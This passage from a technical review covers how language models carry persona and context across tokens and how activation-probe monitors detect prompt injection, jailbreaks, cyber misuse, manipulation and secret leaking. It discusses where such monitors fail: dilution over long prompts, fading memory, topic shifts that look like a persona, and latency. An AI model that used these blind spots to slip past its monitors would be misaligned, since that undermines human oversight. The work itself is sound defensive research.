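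In each of these two layers, the same three heads contributed most for every trait. The researchers asked Qwen to show a trait and zeroed the top heads in layer 20, then those in layers 15 and 19. The trait score dropped sharply, while coherence and exam-question accuracy held steady. Zeroing random heads caused no such drop.

Steering only the three heads also worked better than steering the residual stream at the end of a layer. For the humorous trait in Qwen, Izawa and colleagues calculated the average trait score they could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. It was 60.7 for the heads and 17.8 for the residual stream.

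Heads move information between tokens, so a persona that depends on a few heads probably comes from elsewhere in the text. This is compatible with Xu's result, because a few heads could collect a persona that is spread over many tokens. But the researchers zeroed the heads on both the prompt and the reply, so we can't tell whether the heads retrieve the persona at every token of the reply or act mainly while the model reads the prompt, leaving stored traces for other heads to use.

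Persona is also less localised in some larger models. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B had several layers with such heads, and in Gemma the persona direction turned sharply more than once. Searching a single layer for slow signals could therefore miss part of the persona in these models.

### Steering along slow features

A probe that detects a persona in an activation shows that the information is readable there, but later layers might not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the activation. They can add a direction to see whether later layers respond to it, or remove one to see whether later layers depend on it.

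Bhalla and colleagues tested 30 Temporal SAE features by adding them to the activations. A judge model graded whether the output contained the feature's concept and whether it was still coherent, and the researchers checked the grading by hand. The slow, high-level features gave a better trade-off between expressing the concept and staying coherent than standard SAEs did, including the best public one for the same model. The slow features worked at lower strengths and kept working at higher ones, where standard features often made the model repeat a single word.

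Later layers therefore respond to these directions. The researchers added the steady signal, so the result doesn't show that the model normally relies on one along these directions. The comparison also doesn't separate how slowly a feature changes from what it represents, and a broad subject is easier to work into several coherent sentences than a single word.

Steering supplies the same vector at every token, as re-reading it from earlier tokens would. This may be why steering can change a persona, while Xu's single insertion barely did. Inserting Xu's vector at every token of the reply would test this explanation.

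Lubana and colleagues edited the predictable code from Temporal Feature Analysis while the model followed a random walk on an invented graph. The edits changed the model's predictions for some nodes, so the model was using information in the code for those predictions. Predictions for other nodes did not change. For those, the model may have kept the relevant information outside the code, or it may have recovered it by attending to the earlier steps of the walk, which were still in the text.

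The method also shows that a slow signal need not come from storage. The predictable code is the slower of its two codes, even though the method recomputes it at every token from earlier tokens, which is a form of re-reading.

### Concepts held ready to put into words

Researchers at Anthropic have gone further in testing what a model uses. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied concepts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works in four steps:

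1. Calculate how a small change to an activation would change the final layer, at that token and at every later one.
2. Average the result over tokens in a thousand texts. This gives one matrix J for each layer.
3. Multiply a new activation by J, then apply the model's own conversion from final-layer activations to word scores.
4. Rank the words.

Averaging over many texts identifies the words that an activation generally makes more likely, either at the current token or later. Because the lens includes effects on later tokens, some of the information it detects is what one token makes available to others.

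The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers when the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6, so the model was using the concept. Such concepts never account for more than 10% of the variance of the activations, so a frequency analysis that ranks signals by energy could easily miss them.

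Gurnee and colleagues also measured persistence, or how often the top-ranked word was still top-ranked some tokens later, compared with shuffled positions. Persistence was close to the shuffled level in the first third of the model. It rose sharply about 38% of the way through, peaked in the middle layers, and fell in the last few, where the top word becomes a prediction of the next token. These figures are relative to the shuffled baseline, so they can't be converted into a number of tokens.

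Lists of words give a better idea of how long a concept lasts. When Claude read a list of four blocks of 20 words, each block from one category, the words of a category stayed in the ranking throughout its block and disappeared within a few words of the next one. A fixed half-life, like the one each feature has in a Persistent SAE, would describe this poorly, because the words disappeared when a new category arrived, not after a set number of tokens. The ranking also included animals that the model had not yet read, and each new animal in the list renewed the category, so the persistence isn't necessarily memory of particular words.

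A concept that the model has to track can come and go from token to token. Researchers told Claude to think about citrus fruits and farm animals while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In one layer, words for both subjects ranked high at the fragment "ook" of "crookedly", but no words for either subject were among the top words at "on". The instruction applied to the whole sentence, so this looks more like the model repeatedly reading the concepts from earlier tokens than storing them throughout. The concepts could still have been present at "on" but ranked too low to appear among the top words.

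Gurnee and colleagues studied role-play by looking at the token that opens each of the assistant's turns. The words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high at that token when Claude played one of 40 characters, and also in 12 long conversations where the assistant had drifted away from its usual character, but not when it was being Claude. This is a sign of persona, but a reading at one token per turn can't show whether the signal lasts through the turn.

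Another experiment comes closest to showing how context gets from one token to another. The researchers added a concept such as "lightning" to the activations across the user's message, then asked Claude whether it had noticed an injected thought. Claude named the concept in most trials, but the injection did not make it write "lightning" earlier in the reply. So information can be stored at earlier tokens and affect the output only when it is relevant, without requiring a steady signal in the reply.

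The retrieval depends on a small set of heads. Gurnee and colleagues picked out the 1% of heads in these layers that were best at relaying such concepts between tokens. When they removed these heads, Claude reported the injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Removing the same number of random heads did not lower this rate.

To remove the concepts themselves, the researchers deleted the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words Claude was about to say. Claude still answered multiple-choice questions and classified sentiment almost as well as before. But its accuracy on questions that need an unstated intermediate step fell close to zero when the researchers removed directions across the widest range of layers. In ordinary text, Claude stayed fluent but lost track of things it had inferred from context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the historical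 setting of a speech.

A test on the language of a passage most clearly shows the difference between context that can be read from a model and context that the model uses. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whatever the researchers asked Claude to do with a Spanish text. When they swapped the Spanish direction for the French one and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A monitor could read the same steady signal in both tasks, even though the swap changed only the first answer. A persona signal might similarly be readable throughout and affect what the model says about its role but not how it writes.

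Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model does not have to maintain its state, because attention lets it retrieve what it needs from the earlier text. They expect the concepts held at successive tokens to change more abruptly than human thoughts do. The lightning and citrus experiments fit this suggestion, though neither tested an assigned persona.

### Cutting off the persona text midway

If the model re-reads the persona instruction, a slow pirate signal means that the model can still access the instruction and keeps attending to it. If the signal comes from stored traces, the model has recorded the persona elsewhere and could maintain it without the instruction. If the model infers the persona from its own reply, the signal summarises the style of the reply so far, and a few plain paragraphs might be enough to end it.

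In *Inherited Goal Drift*, one version of Claude successfully switched goals after the researchers rewrote the system prompt, even though its record of profit-seeking was still in the text. The agent was therefore not just inferring its goal from past behaviour. But rewriting the prompt also changes the activations at every later token, which removes any stored traces of the old goal along with the old instruction, so the result doesn't show whether the goal was stored or read again.

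A cleaner experiment would let the model write 200 tokens as a pirate and then stop all later tokens from attending to the persona instruction, in every layer. The activations already computed for the user's message and the first 200 tokens would stay as they were. In a second version, the researchers would recompute those activations as if the instruction had never been there, while keeping the same words. The three explanations predict different results:

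| How the persona lasts | Instruction hidden, activations kept | Instruction hidden, activations recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading the instruction | signal drops at once | signal drops at once |
| Stored traces | signal continues | signal drops at once |
| Inference from the reply | signal continues | signal continues |

The researchers should measure the pirate talk as well as the signal, because either could outlast the other. They would probably find that the model uses a mixture of storing and re-reading. If the signal drops by a third in the first version, at least a third of it came from re-reading. A signal that continues is harder to interpret, because a model that normally re-reads the instruction might switch to another source once the instruction is gone, such as the pirate words in its reply.

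The experiment also needs a control that hides a neutral passage of the same length. Attention weights add up to 1, so hiding any text shifts weight to the remaining tokens and slightly changes the activations. The control would show how large that change is. The first token should stay visible in every condition, because many later tokens attend to it whatever the text is about.

Frequency filters would blur the result. A running average would make a signal that vanished at the cut look like a stored trace slowly fading. A DCT filter would even make the signal start to fall before the cut. To reduce noise without blurring the cut, researchers should average the raw scores over many conversations, aligned at the token where they hid the instruction.

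## What slow components add to behavioural monitoring

A monitor has only one run of each conversation, so it can't average scores over hundreds of repeats as a researcher can. It usually runs while the model is still generating text, and it has to raise an alarm early enough to be useful without raising many false ones. Slow components might help it use information from hundreds of tokens earlier and pick out a faint but lasting signal, such as a persona, from the noise at single tokens.

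### Remembering a prompt injection

Luo and colleagues tested this kind of memory on prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants in text an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. An agent may act on an injection long after reading it, so a monitor is of little use if its record of the injection is gone by then.

The recordings show Llama-3.3-70B working as an agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks with simulated tools. Some recordings contained an injection and others did not. Luo and colleagues kept only failed injections, because a successful one usually ends in an obviously malicious action, which a monitor could detect without any memory of the injection.

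They then fed each recording to a different model, Gemma-2-2B, and ran several sparse autoencoders on its activations. They trained a probe at the last token of the untrusted text to distinguish recordings with an injection from those without, then applied it without retraining at points up to 350 tokens later.

At the end of the untrusted text, probes on standard SAEs and on the Persistent SAE's fast features were the most accurate. Their accuracy then fell towards chance, while probes on the slowest 1% of features (164 of 16,384) lost less accuracy. Luo and colleagues show the accuracies only as curves.

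The features' own memory probably can't explain this. Even the slowest feature that Luo and colleagues list for Gemma keeps less than a trillionth of a value after 350 tokens. To keep half of it, a feature would need a λ of about 0.998. Later tokens probably reactivate the same features, as they do with subjects. Luo and colleagues suggest such reactivation as one of two sources of the signal. If so, Gemma's activations still carry the information, perhaps because later tokens keep attending to the injection, and the running average makes it easier to detect.

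The comparison also leaves out the simplest form of memory, which is to store the monitor's highest score so far. Fast features detect the injection best as it arrives, and a monitor that scores every token could keep the peak score as a single number, which wouldn't decay over 350 tokens or any longer span. Slow features would be more valuable if no single token revealed the injection, but the study doesn't test that case.

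Luo and colleagues also tested whether Gemma uses the signal. They cut each recording at various distances after the injection, asked Gemma whether to flag it, and added a direction to the activation at the last token of the question. They built this direction from the 128 features with the largest probe weights and scaled it to 10% of the activation's length. The direction built from slow features pushed the answer towards "yes" at every distance and had the largest effect. Directions from standard SAEs had small effects or pushed towards "no". Gemma's answer therefore responds to the slow direction, but the researchers added that direction at the question, so the result doesn't show that Gemma had carried it there from the injection.

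The study measures what an outside model retains about an injection, not the acting agent's goal, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test effects on the agent. The agent failed to complete the attacker's task in every positive example, so the labels never required the probe to distinguish an agent that adopted the injected goal from one that ignored it. The injections also came from only two types of attack, and the probe may have learned their wording.

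Two other studies predicted an agent's actions from its own activations. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, had Qwen2.5-7B read an injection in AgentDojo, then used a probe on the model's next activation to predict whether it would carry out the injected instruction. The probe scored an AUC of 0.80, against 0.79 for a baseline that used the visible text and a larger model's forecasts, so the activations added almost nothing. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a probe on the last token before the agent's reply predicted whether the agent was about to leak a secret much better than monitors that read its reasoning. Neither study tested whether slow features would improve the prediction.

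### What smoothing costs

Suppose a probe produces a score at every token with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and a monitor smooths the scores with the running average from the first section. The noise that remains has a standard deviation of

√[ (1 − λ) ÷ (1 + λ) ]

If the true score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there for n tokens, the average rises to 1 − λⁿ. If the score then returns to 0, the average decays from that peak.

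| λ | Noise left | Tokens to reach half of a lasting change | Peak of a five-token event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 1 | 97% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 7 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 7% | 69 | 5% |
| 0.999 | 2% | 693 | 0.5% |

With λ = 0.99, a lasting change as large as the original noise ends up 14 times as large as the remaining noise. A five-token event of the same height peaks at only 0.7 times the remaining noise, which is worse than with no smoothing. The best λ for that event is about 0.78, which has a half-life of roughly three tokens and gives a peak twice as large as the remaining noise. A monitor that must detect both therefore needs at least two averages with different values of λ.

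Smoothing is most useful for slow drift, such as the movement away from the assistant persona that Lu and colleagues measured over many turns. If a score rises steadily, the average lags behind it by λ/(1 − λ) tokens, or 99 tokens for λ = 0.99. That delay hardly matters when the drift takes 5,000 tokens. If the total drift were half as large as the noise in each token's score, nobody could see it at a single token, but after smoothing it would be seven times as large as the remaining noise.

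These figures assume that noise is independent between tokens. If noise at adjacent tokens has correlation ρ, and the correlation shrinks geometrically with distance, the remaining variance is larger by a factor of (1 + λρ)/(1 − λρ). With ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.99, the average leaves 30% of the noise's standard deviation instead of 7%. Averaging doesn't reduce the effect of a subject that lasts for the whole conversation.

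In practice, a small amount of smoothing has worked best. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes that detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Averaging the probe's scores over a sliding window helped up to about 16 tokens, and longer windows made the results worse. A 16-token window reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to 25% of its original value, as does a running average with a half-life of 5.5 tokens. A persona monitor might do better with a longer window, because a persona tends to last longer than harmful content, which can be brief. Still, 16 tokens is far below the hundreds that a slow component usually implies.

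### How existing monitors combine tokens

Any frequency method has to compete with the pooling methods that monitors already use to combine information across tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested six of these on Llama-3.3-70B: the mean score, the maximum, the last token, an average weighted by the scores themselves, an average with learned weights (attention pooling), and the highest average over any short window. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses mean pooling. It averages scores rather than activations, so people can still inspect the score for each token.

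The differences are clearer in long texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on multi-turn conversations and very long prompts. The long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security chats flagged |
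|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention pooling | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention pooling, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |

The mean over token positions is the slowest component, and it dilutes a short attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 500 tokens makes up less than 0.06% of the tokens averaged.

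The running average in the third row has a λ of 0.5, which gives it a half-life of one token, so it is not slow. The probe uses the highest value this average reaches in the text, so each additional token is another chance to cross the threshold. This probably explains part of the probe's 75% false-alarm rate on harmless security chats, compared with 17% on short harmless security requests.

Kramár and colleagues chose the fourth method for further experiments, and their findings informed the probes that Google uses with Gemini. The method averages over ten tokens to reduce noise, then takes the maximum of these averages so that the rest of the text can't dilute the result. Attention pooling can also handle long texts if it is trained on them (last row), but this training took 22 times as much compute.

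These tests favour short memories because a harmful request can occupy a small part of a long text. For a persona that shows equally at every token, the mean over all tokens would be close to ideal. The table therefore doesn't rule out slow components for monitoring personas, but a monitor for both personas and brief harmful acts can't rely on them alone.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) took the maximum of each entry over all tokens before applying a probe, which helped a lot with SAE features but hurt with raw activations. A high value of an SAE feature usually means that its concept appeared somewhere in the text, whereas a high value of a single neuron can mean many things.

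### A memory that can reset

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) sets a harder baseline. Its monitor for Reflection AI's model Beam is a small recurrent network. Like a Persistent SAE, the network updates a memory at each token by mixing the old value with a new one. But a Persistent SAE's λ is fixed after training, while this network computes how much of the old value to keep from the current activation, so it can hold a memory for thousands of tokens and then drop it when the conversation moves on.

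The test set contained 6,282 recordings of agents at work, with a median length of 19,000 tokens. Another model had divided each recording into passages and labelled each passage as harmful or harmless. The scores below are AUCs restricted to false-alarm rates up to 10% and rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe draws on | Locating harmful passages | Recognising sessions that contain harm |
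|---|---|---|
| Current token only | 0.835 | 0.939 |
| Attention pooling over all tokens so far | 0.786 | 0.930 |
| Recurrent memory | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Full attention over all tokens so far | 0.871 | 0.951 |

The probe with no memory of its own is nearly as good as the others at recognising harmful sessions. It scores every token and the monitor keeps the maximum, and each activation already contains a lot of context collected by Beam's attention. Memory helps more with locating the harm. Attention pooling was the worst at this, perhaps because its average still includes passages that ended long ago. A slow component with a fixed half-life has a similar problem, since it still registers a persona or a harmful request for some time after it ends.

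The recurrent monitor may have this problem too. In sessions that contained harm somewhere, it flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless sessions. Alfano and colleagues looked at some of the flagged passages and found that many did seem harmful, so faulty labels account for at least part of the difference.

Training the network with a single label for each session lowered its score for locating harmful requests from 0.90 to 0.64, but slightly raised its score for recognising harmful sessions, from 0.947 to 0.958. Persona datasets also usually label whole conversations, so a probe trained on them may learn to tell pirate conversations from ordinary ones without learning where the pirate persona starts or stops.

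Alfano and colleagues' overview reports that other companies' monitors also have fairly local or fading memory. Anthropic's uses a rolling or running average, Google's uses attention within short windows, and OpenAI's uses attention pooling with a decay. No published study appears to compare slow SAE features with monitors like these on the same tokens and at the same false-alarm rate. Luo and colleagues compared their slow features only with other single-token features.

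### Why smoothing can exaggerate the evidence

Smoothing also affects how researchers judge whether a monitor works. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) studied 202 conversations between people and chatbots, containing 11,639 pairs of user and assistant turns. A judge model had marked the turns in which the assistant was manipulative. Schessl computed 66 measures from the text, not from activations. One of them, semantic velocity, is the distance between the embeddings of successive turns.

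Semantic velocity had a correlation of 0.048 with the manipulation labels, which rose to 0.093 after smoothing with a running average (λ = 0.7). The autocorrelation of semantic velocity from one turn to the next rose much more, from 0.091 to 0.653. Most of that increase comes from the filter, since smoothing pure noise with this λ produces an autocorrelation of 0.7.

A standard significance test treats each turn as a new piece of evidence. But when successive values resemble each other, a thousand turns contain less information than a thousand independent observations. For two signals with lag-1 autocorrelations ρ₁ and ρ₂, the effective sample size is approximately

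n × (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) ÷ (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

Schessl gives an example with 200 turns, in which a measure has an autocorrelation of 0.8 and the labels have an autocorrelation of 0.33. This reduces the effective sample size to about 117, so a correlation of 0.15 between the measure and the labels goes from significant (p = 0.034) to not significant (p = 0.11).

The formula accounts only for the resemblance between successive turns, but whole conversations also differ from one another. Schessl therefore recalculated the correlation many times from random selections of complete conversations. For smoothed semantic velocity, this gave a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.137. The standard calculation greatly overstated the precision, with an interval less than half as wide, from 0.074 to 0.111. The correlation is still above zero, so smoothing didn't create it. However, one user supplied 79% of the turns, and the interval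 doesn't measure how well the result would hold for other people.

Of the 65 correlations that passed the standard tests, only 35 remained significant when Schessl accounted for both kinds of dependence. One cumulative measure had a correlation of 0.186 with manipulation, which fell to 0.024 after Schessl subtracted each conversation's mean from both series. The measure mostly distinguished conversations with more manipulation from those with less and did little to identify which turns were manipulative, a failure that persona probes can share.

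The loss is larger for tokens. For example, a dataset might have 20 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, with one persona label per conversation and scores smoothed with λ = 0.99. If we treat the label's autocorrelation as 1, the formula reduces the 20,000 tokens to about 100 effective observations. Even 100 is too many, because the labels vary only between the 20 conversations.

### False alarms over a long conversation

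A monitor that checks often has many chances to be wrong. If each check on a harmless conversation has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks give

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

and twenty give 64%. Smoothing helps here, because neighbouring averages rise and fall together and so offer fewer separate chances for an error. It also lets the monitor use a lower threshold, since less noise is left. It can't prevent a false alarm that comes from something as lasting as the persona itself.

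Developers have to set the threshold using harmless conversations. Gao calculates that they need at least 59 independent conversations to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the false-alarm rate below 5%. By the same formula, a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000. Extra tokens from the same conversations don't count towards these numbers.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a usable threshold exists. In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. A probe on the average activation over the agent's whole input had an AUC of 0.92 for single attempts, the best of any probe in the experiment. When the threshold allowed false alarms in at most 5% of cases, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out an injection, and with a 10% limit it detected four. The AUC can be high even if a few harmless attempts get the highest scores, but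 those attempts raise the threshold needed to keep false alarms rare.

A probe on the last token had a lower AUC. With the 10% limit on false alarms, it detected 20 of the 38 cases, but its false-alarm rate on new tasks was 19%. The harmless cases used for calibration evidently didn't represent the new ones well enough. So for a slow persona signal, researchers should report how many conversations it detects at a fixed false-alarm rate and how many tokens it needs, along with the AUC.

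### Changes of topic and format that look like a persona

In the earlier pirate example, the default assistant scored 2 when discussing tax and 4 when discussing sailing. If the user moves from tax to sailing, the score rises from 2 to 4 and stays there. If the assistant becomes a pirate while still discussing tax, the score rises from 2 to 5 and stays there. A low-pass filter passes both changes in the same way. A threshold of 4.5 would separate them here, but a topic that raised the score slightly more than sailing does could also cross it.

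The false alarms on security chats suggest that this happens in practice, as do differences between data sources. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds to flag 5% of harmless sessions overall. Among new harmless sessions, the monitor flagged 2.5% of those from their own simulated attacks, 6.9% of those from real use and 19% of those from one outside company, though the last figure is very uncertain. These sources differ in subject, format and style, so it's unclear which difference caused the extra alarms.

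A monitor could correct for some of this. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicts much of the next response's position on the Assistant Axis, so the monitor could subtract the predicted position and track the remainder. This would remove the usual effect of talking about sailing, but also part of any persona that the user's messages had brought out. The correction would need testing on conversations in which topic and persona change separately.

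Filters can also produce such steps on their own at the start of a conversation. One of Schessl's measures uses a window that takes 20 turns to fill. While it fills, the measure nearly always rises, and manipulative turns also happened to be rarer early on. The measure's turn-to-turn change correlated at −0.127 with manipulation over all turns, but at only 0.008 after the window had filled. A running average that starts from zero has a similar warm-up period, during which a constant persona would seem to be growing stronger.

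### Running the monitor alongside the model

DCT filters and averages over a complete response can't run while the model is still generating it. Wilhelm and colleagues average their reward-hacking scores over all of the model's reasoning and over several layers, then make one decision per response. This is enough for reviewing a response before anyone acts on it, but it can't stop the model partway through. Chrabąszcz and colleagues summarise a probe's scores over the model's reasoning with measures such as their trend, their autocorrelation and how long they stay high. This is close to a frequency analysis of a monitor's output, but some of these measures also need the complete reasoning.

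A monitor can compute attention pooling live, without averaging over the whole text again for each new token. The result is one sum divided by another, so the monitor only has to store the two sums and add the new token's contribution to each. Kramár and colleagues and Alfano and colleagues both use this method.

Live monitoring adds some delay. Alfano and colleagues held back each generated token until its score had arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and the monitor sharing the model's processors, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the monitor a separate processor reduced the drop in output to 0.6%. Smoothing adds a further delay that faster hardware can't reduce. With λ = 0.99, an agent can write and run a short command before a change of persona has moved the average halfway to its new level.

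A probe is also specific to one layer of one model. The activation vectors that Alfano and colleagues used have 5,120 entries, while Gemma-2-2B's have 2,304, so a probe's weights can't be copied from one model to the other. Izawa and colleagues found that a persona direction can change sharply from one layer to the next within a single model. Features generally decay more slowly in larger models, so timescales differ too. A new model therefore needs its own features, probes and threshold.

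All of this requires access to activations, which companies that offer their models only over the internet generally don't give to customers. If a model's weights are public, outsiders can get activations by running the saved text through it again, as *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* does. Otherwise they can run the text through a different open model, as Luo and colleagues did with Gemma. This works for any text, but the activations come from the other model, so it would miss a persona or goal that comes from the original model's weights and has not yet affected what it writes.

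Gao points out that a model calculates its activations from the text, so they can't contain information that an ideal classifier couldn't work out from the same text. This assumes that the classifier sees everything the model saw, including any hidden instructions, and knows how that model responds. Real classifiers aren't ideal, and reading activations can take much less compute than running a second language model over every conversation.

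Slow features needn't take much computation either. A trained Persistent SAE switches each feature on or off by a fixed threshold, so a monitor can calculate the 164 slowest features for Gemma without calculating the other 16,220. That takes about 380,000 weights, close to the 350,000 in Alfano and colleagues' entire monitor.
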